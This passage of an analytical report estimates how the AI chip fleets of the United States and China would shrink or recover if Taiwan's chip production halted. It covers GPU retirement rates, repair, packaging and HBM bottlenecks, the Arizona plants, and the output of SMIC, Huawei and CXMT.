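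Sarı, who tracks the posted prices of 75 rental companies, found that scarcity has raised prices for some old chips but not others. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median price for chips released from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60 an hour. For chips released before 2020, it fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The two groups clearly moved in opposite directions, though small changes mean little because the set of companies and listings varies from month to month.

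Resale prices have fallen more steeply than rents. Cao and colleagues found that a V100, which launched at $10,000, sold for $60 in March 2026, and that a smaller version of the A100 had lost 84% of its $12,000 launch price. Duprey reports that CoreWeave cites resale values of 95% for the A100 and H100, but given these prices, that figure can't hold for the second-hand market in general.

A working V100 sells for $60 because it costs more to run than a newer chip doing the same work. Cao and colleagues calculate that, for a mid-sized model of 70 billion parameters, V100s on average grid power produce over 40 times the carbon emissions of current hardware for the same output, with most of the difference due to electricity use. A data centre with a limited power supply therefore has good reason to replace its V100s when it can get Blackwells. During a halt it would have no replacements and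 would leave the V100s running unless power ran short.

Cloud companies' retirement dates support this. Google shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch by Zeoli's count. Microsoft retired the V100 eight years after launch, and both companies retired the K80 after about seven. None of these chips had stopped working. Nvidia had also ended support for the V100's generation in the latest version of CUDA, the software that programs use to run on its GPUs. If chip production stopped, Nvidia's programmers could keep supporting old models for as long as customers needed them.

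### Repair without new parts

Most server repairs involve swapping a part, so how quickly servers were retired during a halt would depend on who had spares. AI processors would be the hardest part to replace. A data-centre technician cannot remove one bad HBM stack from its interposer and fit another, so the whole module has to be replaced, and a new one needs a die and packaging from TSMC. The supply would be limited to the replacement modules that Nvidia, server makers and owners had in storage when production stopped.

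Other parts fail too, and a broken part worth a few hundred dollars can idle all eight GPUs in a server. In Meta's 54-day record, 21 interruptions came from server components such as network cards, storage, power supplies and processors. At that rate, such failures would affect about 7% of servers a year. The old machines of Cao and colleagues did worse, with seven dead parts other than GPUs in 16 servers.

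Without access to Taiwan's server assemblers, owners would have trouble getting spare circuit boards and replacement machines, even if their GPUs still worked. ReviveMoE (2026), which proposes a way to keep AI models running through hardware faults, cites IBM's report of hardware failures of 2% to 5% a month in its own AI clusters. Only the vendor could repair many of these failures. If the vendor's workshop or its supplier were behind a blockade, machines needing those repairs would stay out of service.

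Network parts would be a smaller problem at first. Switches and cables caused 35 of Meta's 419 interruptions, or about 1.4 a year for every 100 GPUs. Large clusters also use optical links, which carry data between racks as light and contain lasers that wear out. Chinese companies are among the biggest makers of these links, so American owners could probably still buy them after an earthquake in Taiwan but not during a war with China. Power supplies caused only three of Meta's interruptions and are easier to replace, since they use older types of chips that many countries can make.

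Owners could make up for many missing spares by taking parts from broken machines. Suppose ten servers with eight GPUs each have one dead GPU apiece. Switching off all ten would idle 70 good GPUs. If the owner instead dismantles two of the servers and uses their good GPUs to repair the other eight, eight servers keep running and six GPUs are left as spares.

Cao and colleagues showed that such work is feasible on a small scale. They bought used processors, memory and motherboards as well as GPUs, and kept 10% extra GPUs to cover failures. The work is easier if the owner has planned for it. Vincent (2026), in *AI's GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem*, reports recycling executive Linda Li's view that operators should plan the next use of AI hardware before installing it. Newer designs may make cannibalisation harder because they combine more parts in one unit. The H100s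 at Delta, for instance, share a module with a general-purpose processor, so a fault in one can take both out of service.

Gentler use would also help the chips last longer. Cui and colleagues link some lost connections between GPU and server to repeated heating and cooling, and Delta's engineers noticed that the GPU's control processor often crashed during demanding AI workloads. Owners could cap the power that each chip draws, cool the rooms more and avoid sudden swings in load. They could also move ageing chips from training to running models, where one fault stops a few GPUs instead of thousands.

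But slowing chips down immediately reduces the work they do. Suppose a power cap reduces the speed of a fleet by 10% and cuts its annual retirement rate from 6% to 3% (both effects are guesses). It would take more than three years for the capped fleet to have more computing power than the uncapped one, and about seven years for it to catch up in total work done. A company that expected a halt of one or two years would do better to run its chips at full speed.

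### Three retirement rates

If advanced chip production stops, the retirement rate has to include chips that fail, chips stuck in servers that lack replacement parts, and servers stripped for parts. It should leave out faults that a restart fixes.

The low rate is 2% a year. It assumes that GPUs fail permanently about as often as at Delta, a little under 1% a year, and that owners lose about as many more to other faults. That is plausible after an earthquake in Taiwan, when spare parts could still come from the rest of Asia.

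The middle rate of permanent loss is 5% a year. If half of the faulty GPUs in Meta's Llama 3 job were beyond repair, along with 8% of those with memory faults, the permanent loss was about 3% a year. The same assumptions give less than 1% for the later job on 32,000 GPUs, so 2% is a reasonable middle value for GPU faults. Ordinary parts break in 7% of servers, which adds another 2% if parts from one donor server can repair four others. The last percentage point allows for network parts and ageing.

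The high rate is 15% a year. Even the lower of IBM's figures, 2% a month, adds up to 24 failures a year per 100 machines. If owners could not fix about 60% of those failures without the vendor, they would lose roughly 15% of their machines each year. A war that cut off spare parts from all over East Asia could produce such a rate, especially if owners ran their chips at full load and rarely cannibalised machines for parts. A 15% rate implies an average life of six to seven years, just above the three to six years that Epoch AI assumes for normal times. A much higher rate would be hard to reconcile with the many chips still working after seven to nine years.

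If the rate stays constant, the share left after *n* years is (1 − rate)ⁿ.

| Retirement rate | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, 2% | 98% | 94% | 90% | 85% |
| Middle, 5% | 95% | 86% | 77% | 66% |
| High, 15% | 85% | 61% | 44% | 27% |

The earlier example of 100 chips used a rate of one in ten, which is between the middle and high cases. At the three rates, the roughly 36 million H100e in the United States would fall to about 33, 28 or 16 million after five years without deliveries.

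The eight-year column is the least certain because chips could start to wear out faster. If the middle rate doubled after the fifth year, 56% of the fleet would be left after eight years instead of 66%.

The United States and China might also lose chips at different rates. Owners of smuggled Nvidia chips, which made up more than a third of China's stock at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's median estimate, can't count on Nvidia for repairs. But China has a huge electronics industry that could keep making circuit boards, power supplies and optical links while American owners searched for spares. If the American fleet shrank by 15% a year and the Chinese fleet by 5%, the American lead would fall from about seven to one now to four to one after five years, even if China made no new AI chips. If the rates were reversed, the lead would grow to more than twelve to one.

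## What can still be made outside Taiwan

Repairs and careful use can only slow the decline of a fleet. For the American fleet to grow again, its owners would need new chips from factories outside Taiwan. The scarcest of the three inputs would again set the limit:

**AI chips a month = the smallest of: chips the wafers allow, chips the packaging lines can join, chips the HBM supply can equip**

In case A, Taiwan's plants stop today and South Korea's keep working. Handel Jones of the research firm International Business Strategies estimates that TSMC's Arizona plant can process about 30,000 wafers a month. He is cited in SETN's *紐時：輝達、蘋果仍仰賴台製晶片 台積電亞利桑那廠難改變現況* (2026), a Taiwanese broadcaster's account of a New York Times article. A wafer has room for about 60 dies of the largest size. If 50 of them work, each wafer yields 25 Blackwell chips, which have two dies each. The plant could then supply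 about 750,000 chips a month.

Capacity for the other two steps, advanced packaging and HBM, is easier to express as a share of current world output. Vendors now deliver about 3 million H100e a month, or 1.2 million Blackwells. TSMC does about 90% of advanced packaging by Akimitsu's figure, and other Taiwanese companies do some of the rest, so 5% is a reasonable guess for the share outside Taiwan. For HBM, the example assumes the two South Korean makers supply 80%.

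| Step | Surviving capacity | Blackwell chips a month |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers in Arizona | 30,000 wafers a month | 750,000 |
| Packaging outside Taiwan | 5% of present world output | 60,000 |
| HBM from South Korea | 80% of present world output | 960,000 |

Packaging capacity outside Taiwan would limit production to 60,000 chips a month, equivalent to 150,000 H100s, or 5% of present output. More than 90% of the dies made in Arizona would go into storage because they could not be packaged. The inputs are rough estimates, but packaging would remain the bottleneck unless the share of packaging capacity outside Taiwan were about twelve times as high as assumed.

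Logic wafers are less of a problem than Taiwan's share of chipmaking suggests. AI chips use only about 12% of the world's advanced logic, so a plant with roughly a tenth of TSMC's advanced capacity could supply more than half of their dies if it made nothing else. Designs that need a 3 nm process, such as Nvidia's Rubin, would have to wait for the next Arizona plant.

### Arizona's wafers still go to Taiwan

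Jones estimates that Taiwan produces 250,000 to 300,000 advanced wafers a month, which leaves TSMC's Arizona plant with 10% to 12% of the company's supply. He thinks the plant helps but can't change the situation much. For AI chips, he is too pessimistic about wafers but right about finished chips, because packaging limits how many can be completed.

As of December 2026, chips made in Arizona still have to be sent to Taiwan for packaging, according to SETN. Nellis and Cherney of Reuters reported in April that "many" of the chips were sent there, and that Apple and Nvidia were already buying chips from the plant. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* counts the Arizona plant among the sources the United States would still have in a war. The plant could still make dies, but it would add very little computing power until the United States has its own packaging lines.

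Two packaging projects in Arizona should fill the gap, though not before 2028. Amkor, an American packaging company, is building a plant in Peoria and expects production to start in early 2028. TSMC aims to have its own CoWoS lines in Arizona before 2029, according to Nellis and Cherney. In June 2026, TSMC signed a ten-year agreement to buy packaging and testing from Amkor, but Amkor gave no volumes in its announcement. New plants take time to reach full output, so volume packaging in the United States probably won't begin until late 2028 or 2029.

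TrendForce's *AI Ignites Chip Arms Race for Advanced Capacity* lists SPIL, Amkor and Intel as the companies that take packaging orders TSMC has no room for. SPIL is Taiwanese, so a halt would probably stop it too. Amkor has plants in South Korea. Intel's method, EMIB, connects dies through small silicon bridges instead of a full interposer, so designers would have to rework a chip made for TSMC's CoWoS before Intel could package it.

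TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth, and that he welcomed Intel's alternative. But in October, 张 (2026) reported in *台积电法说会*, Wei said he believed that only TSMC was making packages five times the size of a reticle (the largest area a lithography machine can print at once) in volume. Wei has an obvious interest in saying so, but if he is right, rivals could not immediately package the largest AI chips, and the 5% in the example is too high.

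### Money pledged and chips shipped

On 4 December 2026, Wei pledged another $100 billion for TSMC's American operations at a groundbreaking ceremony near Phoenix attended by President Trump. Deutscher's *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (2026) reports that this adds to $265 billion in earlier commitments. The total could therefore reach $365 billion, but EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026) notes that the latest formal statements from TSMC and the US government still list $265 billion.

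The pledges are a poor guide to output in the next few years. TSMC had announced the previous $100 billion, for several more wafer plants and packaging plants, only in July. When analysts asked for a timetable, Wei said he had a plan but no firm schedule. The Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) puts the planned total at 12 facilities. In May 2026, only one wafer plant was running, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026).

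Deutscher reports that that plant will have made over 100 million chips for Apple by the end of 2026, and that AMD has shipped millions of processors from it. But phone processors are small. If a wafer yields about 500 of them, Apple's 100 million chips would take about 200,000 wafers, or less than seven months of the plant's present capacity.

TSMC has finished the building for its second Arizona plant, is installing the machines and has brought volume production forward to the third quarter of 2027. The plant will use a 3 nm process, so it could make dies for the newest AI chips. By then, TSMC expects to be making 1.6 nm chips in Taiwan. Taiwanese rules require the company's foreign plants to stay at least one generation behind, and SETN reports that Arizona is about two generations behind.

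Once all the announced plants are finished, about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and below will be in Arizona, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*, which gives no completion date. TSMC plans 13 new advanced plants in Taiwan over the next several years and five or six abroad. The Trump administration wants domestic factories to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of its term, but the present building schedule falls far short of that goal.

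Even a finished plant would need outside help to keep running. The Stimson Center describes a network of more than 300 Taiwanese companies in chip design, fabrication, packaging and testing, which other countries would struggle to copy. Arizona's engineers could probably keep existing machines going for a while without Taiwan, but replacing specialist parts and solving new production problems would be harder. Assuming Jones's full 30,000 wafers a month is therefore optimistic for a long halt.

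### Samsung, Intel and Rapidus

Samsung nominally has the largest block of other advanced capacity. Varadarajan and colleagues put South Korea's share of world capacity below 10 nm at 31% in 2022, and Samsung also makes HBM and does its own packaging. In case A, it could in principle carry out all three steps in one country. However, TrendForce finds that both Samsung and Intel lag TSMC at 3 nm.

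Samsung pledged $45 billion for two factories in Taylor, Texas, and then had trouble finding customers. Tesla became the first customer in July 2025, according to World Trade Scanner's *Taiwan Chip Risk*. In January 2026, Deutsche Bank analysts thought Taylor was probably the first choice for companies seeking an alternative to TSMC, according to a post on SemiWiki. But they expected TSMC's share of advanced contract manufacturing to fall only from 95% to 90%.

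Intel's newest process, 18A, entered production in 2026, according to Zeng (2026) of the market research firm IDC. Nvidia has invested $5 billion in Intel and agreed to work with it on AI chips, and Apple's engineers have been evaluating Intel's factories. None of this amounts to large orders for AI chips. TSMC even made Intel's own AI chip, Gaudi 3. Deutsche Bank's analysts saw potential in 14A, the process after 18A, but thought much work remained.

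Rapidus, which the Japanese government backs, is the furthest from volume production. It has run a pilot line for 2 nm chips in Hokkaido since 2025 and has been aiming for volume production in 2027. A pilot line proves that a process works but makes too few wafers to affect the supply of AI chips. TSMC also plans a 3 nm plant in Japan, which would probably be more useful to AI chip designers because they already use that process.

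Nvidia and Google have designed their chips for TSMC's processes, so they could not immediately use spare capacity at Samsung or Intel. CSET says that, in general, one manufacturer's logic chips are not direct substitutes for another's. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts that changing foundries takes about five years, because a customer has to learn the new technology, make test chips and wait for the foundry to prepare capacity.

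TSMC's five-year figure is for normal business, and Wei gave it in answer to a question about competitors. In a halt, designers would accept worse chips and governments would make room on production lines. Moving an existing design might then take one to two years, though that is a guess. Creative Strategies' *The GPU Tsunami* estimates that demand for leading-edge wafers is at 110% to 120% of available capacity, so any new AI chips would displace other products.

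| Factory | Process | State in December 2026 | AI chips it could supply now |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first plant | 4 nm | about 30,000 wafers a month | dies for 1.9 million H100e a month, but packaging for very few |
| TSMC Arizona, second plant | 3 nm | machines going in, production due by the third quarter of 2027 | none |
| Samsung, South Korea | 3 nm and others | in production | few until designers adapt their chips |
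| Samsung, Texas | 2 nm | first customer is Tesla | few or none |
| Intel, United States | 18A | in production | few until designers adapt their chips |
| Rapidus, Japan | 2 nm | pilot line | none |

### Memory, and what changes in case B

Memory is scarce. Nvidia has signed a multi-year deal with SK Hynix for HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, according to The Next Web's *TSMC breaks ground on more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi*. TSMC says makers of phones and other consumer devices are struggling with rising component prices, and Wei mentioned a memory company's 86% gross margin. IDC estimated in December that AI orders and supply agreements took up about half of available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*.

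In case A, the shortage of HBM would probably turn into a surplus. SK Hynix and Samsung could keep making it, but with most packaging lines stopped, AI chip designers could use only a small part of it. The rest could be stored until packaging recovered. Samsung makes its own base die for HBM4, the layer at the bottom of the stack that controls the memory, but SK Hynix relies on TSMC for it and might have to return to an older generation of HBM or find another manufacturer.

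Case B would remove the Korean memory supply and leave only Micron, which makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan and has only begun to build up production in the United States. Chinese memory makers would be very unlikely to sell to American chip designers during a war over Taiwan.

If Micron supplies the remaining 20% of HBM and could keep a quarter of its production going, that would be enough for 60,000 Blackwells a month, the same as the packaging limit in the example. But case B would also cut off Amkor's and Samsung's packaging plants in South Korea, leaving Intel as the main packager. Few current AI chips fit Intel's packaging method, so American output of new AI chips would be close to zero at first, however many wafers the Arizona plant made.

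Chip supply would also recover differently in the two cases. In case A, every new packaging line in Arizona would add finished chips, because memory would be available. In case B, those lines would soon run out of HBM. Stored memory might last a few months, but after that the United States would have to wait for Korean exports to resume or for Micron to expand outside East Asia.

### Chips already in the pipeline

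At the start of a halt, the pipeline would contain chips that customers had bought but not yet switched on, finished chips that vendors still held, and wafers and packages in process at TSMC.

The first part is the 10 to 20 million H100e already counted in the 50 million delivered. These chips could keep the world's working stock rising for three to six months, but if a third of them were with server assemblers in Taiwan, a blockade would trap 3 to 7 million H100e.

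Vendors' stocks of finished chips would add to the 50 million. Vendors can sell everything they make, so they plausibly hold one month of deliveries, about 3 million H100e. Their customers probably don't hold much more in reserve. Wei said that TSMC checks the progress of its customers' data centres, down to the racks, to make sure its chips don't end up in storage.

The size of the third part can be estimated from TSMC's accounts. In July 2026, TSMC held 87 days of inventory, which includes raw materials and finished wafers as well as work in process. This is close to the average lead time for chips in general, which the Hoover Institution (2023) puts at 12 weeks before the 2021 shortage and 17 weeks during it. If AI chips are typical of TSMC's production, three months of work in process would be about 9 million H100e. Nearly all of it would be in Taiwan. TSMC might save part of it after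 an earthquake, but in a blockade or war the rest of the world would get almost none.

| Part of the pipeline | Million H100e | After an earthquake | In a blockade or war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold but not yet running | 10 to 20 | nearly all arrives | chips in Taiwan trapped |
| Finished, held by vendors | about 3 | nearly all available | only chips outside Taiwan |
| In process at TSMC | about 9 | some recoverable | almost all lost |

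A halt today would therefore leave the world with between 43 million and 62 million H100e. The low figure applies if a blockade trapped 7 million and vendors had no stocks elsewhere, and the high figure if everything in the pipeline eventually arrived. The midpoint is close to the 50 million already delivered. Uncertainty about the pipeline matters more for the first half-year, when new servers would still be arriving and could hide the effect of the halt, than for the lasting balance of power.

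The chip industry reached a similar conclusion in 2022 about how long companies could operate without Taiwan's chips. The Biden administration had urged the industry to study the risk, and the Semiconductor Industry Association hired McKinsey to write a confidential report. The New York Times obtained the report for a February 2026 investigation, which The Spokesman-Review reprinted. According to the article's text in World Trade Scanner, many of the biggest American technology companies had enough chips to operate for several months before their businesses broke down.

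That finding covers chips of every kind and predates the boom in AI chips. A phone maker has nothing to sell once its processors run out, but a company that rents out AI computing can keep renting out its installed chips for years, even though it can't expand. "Several months" is therefore a good estimate of when deliveries would stop, but not of when AI developers would run out of computing power.

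### From 20 months to 15 years

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* relays two very different estimates of recovery time. One is that other companies would take 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and the other is that microprocessor production would be at the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

The essay takes its estimate of 20 months to catch up from a report, but doesn't explain the report's assumptions. If catching up means matching TSMC's technology, 20 months is optimistic but conceivable, provided rivals have their usual access to machines, materials and engineers. Intel's 18A is already in production, and Samsung has a 2 nm process for its Taylor plant. If catching up means replacing TSMC's volume, 20 months is far too short. TSMC chose its Phoenix site in 2020, started production there in 2024 and still makes only about a tenth of its advanced wafers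 in Arizona.

The 15-year estimate comes from a 2022 discussion of a war or embargo that destroys Taiwan's chip industry. It assumes that other countries would have to replace Taiwan's suppliers of materials as well as its factories, and would need decades to regain the engineering knowledge. World output would fall to the level of the early 2000s only if plants in South Korea, Japan and the United States also stopped for lack of Taiwanese inputs. That might happen for some months, but those countries seem unlikely to go 15 years without finding substitutes. The estimate also predates the start of production in Arizona.

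TSMC says it needs five to seven years to develop a new process, build the capacity and reach high-volume production. After a halt, though, AI companies could make do with existing processes, and they would need far fewer wafers than the whole electronics industry. Their recovery would depend mainly on packaging plants, which can be built faster than wafer plants. Amkor planned to begin production at its packaging plant in Peoria, Arizona, two to three years after starting construction.

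This rough forecast for case A assumes a halt at the end of 2026 and uses the announced dates. Present output is about 36 million H100e a year. In 2027, packaging capacity outside Taiwan would limit output to 5% of that, or about 2 million. If Amkor opened on time and doubled the available capacity, output would be about 4 million in 2028. If TSMC's packaging lines in Arizona then started in 2029 and total output reached 30% of the present level, it would be about 11 million that year. The first Arizona wafer plant could supply enough dies for twice that number.

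These amounts are small next to the growth companies now expect, but they would be enough to stop the American fleet from shrinking. At the middle retirement rate of 5%, the United States would lose about 1.8 million of its 36 million H100e in the first year. The surviving factories could replace roughly that many if American owners got all of their output. From 2028 the fleet would grow. A lack of Taiwanese engineers to set up the new packaging lines could delay that growth by a year or more, and in case B it could not begin until someone outside the war zone could supply HBM.

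## What China can make and what it has stored

If Taiwan's plants stopped and the rest of Asia kept working, American designers would have dies and memory but hardly any packaging. China, by contrast, has large packaging companies and a manufacturer that can make AI dies, but very little HBM. Huawei, the biggest Chinese designer of AI chips, relies on Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) for most of its new dies and increasingly on ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) for memory. Both manufacture in mainland China, so an earthquake or blockade that stopped TSMC would not stop them.

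### 7 nm chips without extreme ultraviolet machines

Export controls keep extreme ultraviolet machines out of China, so SMIC prints its finest layers with the previous generation, which uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The wavelength limits how fine a line a machine can print in one exposure:

**finest line ≈ 0.28 × wavelength ÷ lens aperture**

The factor of 0.28 is close to the practical limit. DUV light has a wavelength of 193 nm, and the best lenses have an aperture of 1.35, which gives lines 40 nm wide. With gaps of the same width, the pattern repeats every 80 nm. The densest wiring on a 7 nm-class chip repeats about every 40 nm. An extreme ultraviolet machine, with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, can print wiring this dense in a single exposure.

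SMIC has to pattern the same layer several times. In the simplest version, the scanner prints every second line, another tool etches those lines into the wafer, and the scanner then prints the lines in between. In another version, a thin film forms on both sides of each printed line, and removing the original line leaves two thinner ones. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips with DUV machines in 2018, so the method is well proven. Chinese factories can buy ASML's NXT:1980 scanner. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) consider it fully able to make 7 nm-class logic, and probably finer chips if cost doesn't matter.

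Multiple exposures mainly slow production. If a layer needs three exposures instead of one, a machine finishes a third as many layers a day, and each exposure needs its own etching, coating and cleaning. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to packaged chip, versus about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

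Repeated patterning also lowers yield, the share of dies that work. The second set of lines must land within a few nanometres of the first, and each extra step can introduce a defect. If 20 extra passes each ruined 1% of the dies, together they would ruin about 18%.

Epoch AI finds that N+3, SMIC's best process in mass production, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin. SMIC's next process should be only about 20% denser. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make nothing denser than a 5 nm equivalent before the end of the decade.

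### Estimates of capacity and yield

Estimates of China's advanced capacity differ by a factor of three. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these figures conservative. Nikkei's sources put all of China's capacity below 20,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*. UBS estimated 30,000 to 50,000 for 2025, but its category seems to include 22 nm and 28 nm processes, so its figure for 7 nm would be lower.

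Any of these would be a small share of SMIC's total capacity. AnySilicon reports that SMIC could make 1.097 million wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, counted in the older 8-inch size, or about 490,000 of the 12-inch wafers used for advanced chips. Of that total, 60,000 wafers would be 12% and 20,000 would be 4%. SMIC has little spare capacity. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that its factories ran at 93.7% of capacity that quarter.

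Nikkei reports that China aims to make 100,000 advanced wafers a month within one to two years, but equipment is an obstacle. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told analysts that the company had bought some key equipment early but might not be able to use it this year because the matching tools had not arrived. Companies linked to Huawei are also building factories, and Patel and colleagues cite reports that these could together outproduce SMIC in 2026. However, Nikkei's sources still described pilot lines and development work.

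SMIC does not publish its yields, so they have to come from a model. A common one assumes that defects fall at random across the wafer:

**yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)**

Epoch AI assumes that 70% of the dies for Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone processor work, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre for a 137 mm² die. At that defect rate, 18% of the roughly 665 mm² dies for last year's Ascend 910C would work. Huawei cut the die to about 400 mm² for its current chip, the Ascend 950, which raises the estimated yield to 35%. A wafer also holds more of the smaller dies, so the number of working dies per wafer rises from about 14 to 50. These estimates are sensitive to the 70% assumption. With half as many defects, 59% of the Ascend 950 dies would work, and with twice as many, 12%.

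### From wafers to finished Ascends

Suppose Huawei gets 20,000 wafers a month for AI chips, the most Patel and colleagues thought the Ascend series would need and slightly more than Nikkei's figure for all of China. Each Ascend 950 has two compute dies. Suppose also that its packaging yield is 80%, the figure Epoch AI uses for the 910C.

| Step | Assumption | Result each month |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 20,000 | 20,000 wafers |
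| Dies per wafer | 140 | 2.8 million dies |
| Yield | 35% | 980,000 good dies |
| Dies per chip | 2 | enough for 490,000 chips |
| Packaging yield | 80% | 390,000 working chips |
| Computing power per chip | 0.5 H100e | about 200,000 H100e |

That comes to 4.7 million chips a year, or about 2.4 million H100e, since each chip's 8-bit speed is about half that of an H100. The higher defect rate would lower this to 0.8 million H100e, and the lower rate would raise it to 4 million.

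Memory limits production to far fewer chips than the wafers would allow. The Ascend 950DT, the version with HBM, needs four stacks. Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, will supply Huawei with enough HBM for about 240,000 of these chips in 2026, or 120,000 H100e. That is 5% of the number the wafers would allow. A year earlier, Patel and colleagues made a similar prediction that CXMT would produce 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of the older 910C, which uses eight stacks. Memory is still the limit at the worst of the three yields, when SMIC could supply dies for 1.7 million chips a year.

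Huawei has found two ways around the limit, which is why its actual output is much higher. It has used up old stores of foreign HBM in the 910C, and it has designed a version of the 950 that needs no HBM. The 950PR probably uses memory close to LPDDR, the type found in phones, which CXMT makes in large quantities. Splitting Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 by source of memory gives:

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100e |
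|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Chinese, not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | foreign HBM, stored or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips. Without foreign memory, the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s would remain, three quarters of it from 950PRs.

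A 950PR moves data to and from memory at 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. The lower speed matters little while a model processes a prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, but it slows the model down when it generates the answer. H100e does not account for this difference, or for software, where Huawei is well behind Nvidia. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips. Ascends rated at 500,000 H100e are therefore less useful than 500,000 H100s, particularly for training.

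### Epoch AI's forecast to 2028

In September 2026, Epoch AI forecast that Huawei would make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia that year, the equivalent of 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips compared with 23 million. At the edges of the forecast's confidence intervals, Huawei's output reaches only 6% of Nvidia's. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) alone, that figure could stay at around 1% through 2028.

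The 1% figure assumes that CXMT raises its HBM capacity, as SemiAnalysis projects, from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It also assumes that Huawei's share of this output falls from 75% to 65% as other Chinese designers compete for it, and that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT, all of it for Huawei. Chips are assumed to appear five months after the memory wafers enter the factory. The figure excludes smuggled HBM, existing stockpiles and chips like the 950PR that don't use HBM.

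Huawei's output is forecast to grow from about 120,000 H100e in 2026 to just under 1 million in 2028, but that is still only about 1% of Nvidia's, which approaches 100 million. A halt in Taiwan would remove most of Nvidia's output. Plants outside Taiwan might make about 2 million H100e in 2027, and Huawei's production would no longer be negligible by comparison. The 1% share therefore doesn't indicate where China would stand after a halt.

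More generous forecasts of Huawei's output make little difference to the comparison in normal times. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, yet estimates that these would provide only 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with enough HBM for every die. At the 0.76 H100e per chip that Epoch AI uses elsewhere, that would be 3.8 million H100e.

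Memory bandwidth is another measure that favours Huawei, and it may be the better guide for running large models. By this measure, Huawei's HBM-based output reaches the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s in 2028, or 3.2% of Nvidia's. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) adds that Huawei has brought its plans forward and now aims for a sevenfold gain in performance over two generations, partly by designing for less precise arithmetic. A count based on 8-bit operations would miss some of that gain.

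The highest figure comes from a rough calculation for 2030. If Chinese factories could process 2 million wafers of ordinary memory a month by the end of that year and used 30% of them for HBM, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. Epoch AI presents this as an optimistic case, and some other estimates put China's capacity at 1.4 million wafers. That output would still leave Huawei far behind in normal times, but four years into a halt, 12 million H100e a year would be several times everything China had acquired by the end of 2025. However, CXMT can process only roughly 260,000 to 300,000 wafers a month today, and an expansion on that scale needs years of deliveries of foreign machines.

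### CXMT's progress with HBM

CXMT is getting better at making HBM, but more slowly than its factory plans suggest. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the generation that Nvidia's Blackwell chips use. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* put mass production in 2027 at the earliest. According to *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026), Reuters then reported in October that CXMT would start regular production within two months, although only 20% to 30% of its chips worked, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix.

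Companies normally wait for better yields before starting production. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, attributes CXMT's early start to China's memory shortage and to restrictions on importing critical equipment.

The yield is hard to raise because every layer in a stack has to work. If the 20% to 30% refers to complete stacks of eight layers, each layer and its connections succeed about 84% of the time, since 0.84 to the eighth power is about 0.25. SK Hynix's 70% requires a success rate of about 96% per layer. Moving from 84% to 90% would raise CXMT's yield to 43%, and its output per wafer by about 70%, without new machines, so it would be one of the few sources of growth during a halt that an embargo couldn't block.

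Futurum's *Escape Velocity*, a consultancy's optimistic account, puts China one generation behind in HBM, with CXMT shipping HBM3E equivalents in 2026 and HBM4 following in 2027. The October yields make that schedule hard to believe. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late November. Huawei was shipping chips with its own brand of HBM but did not say who manufactured the memory.

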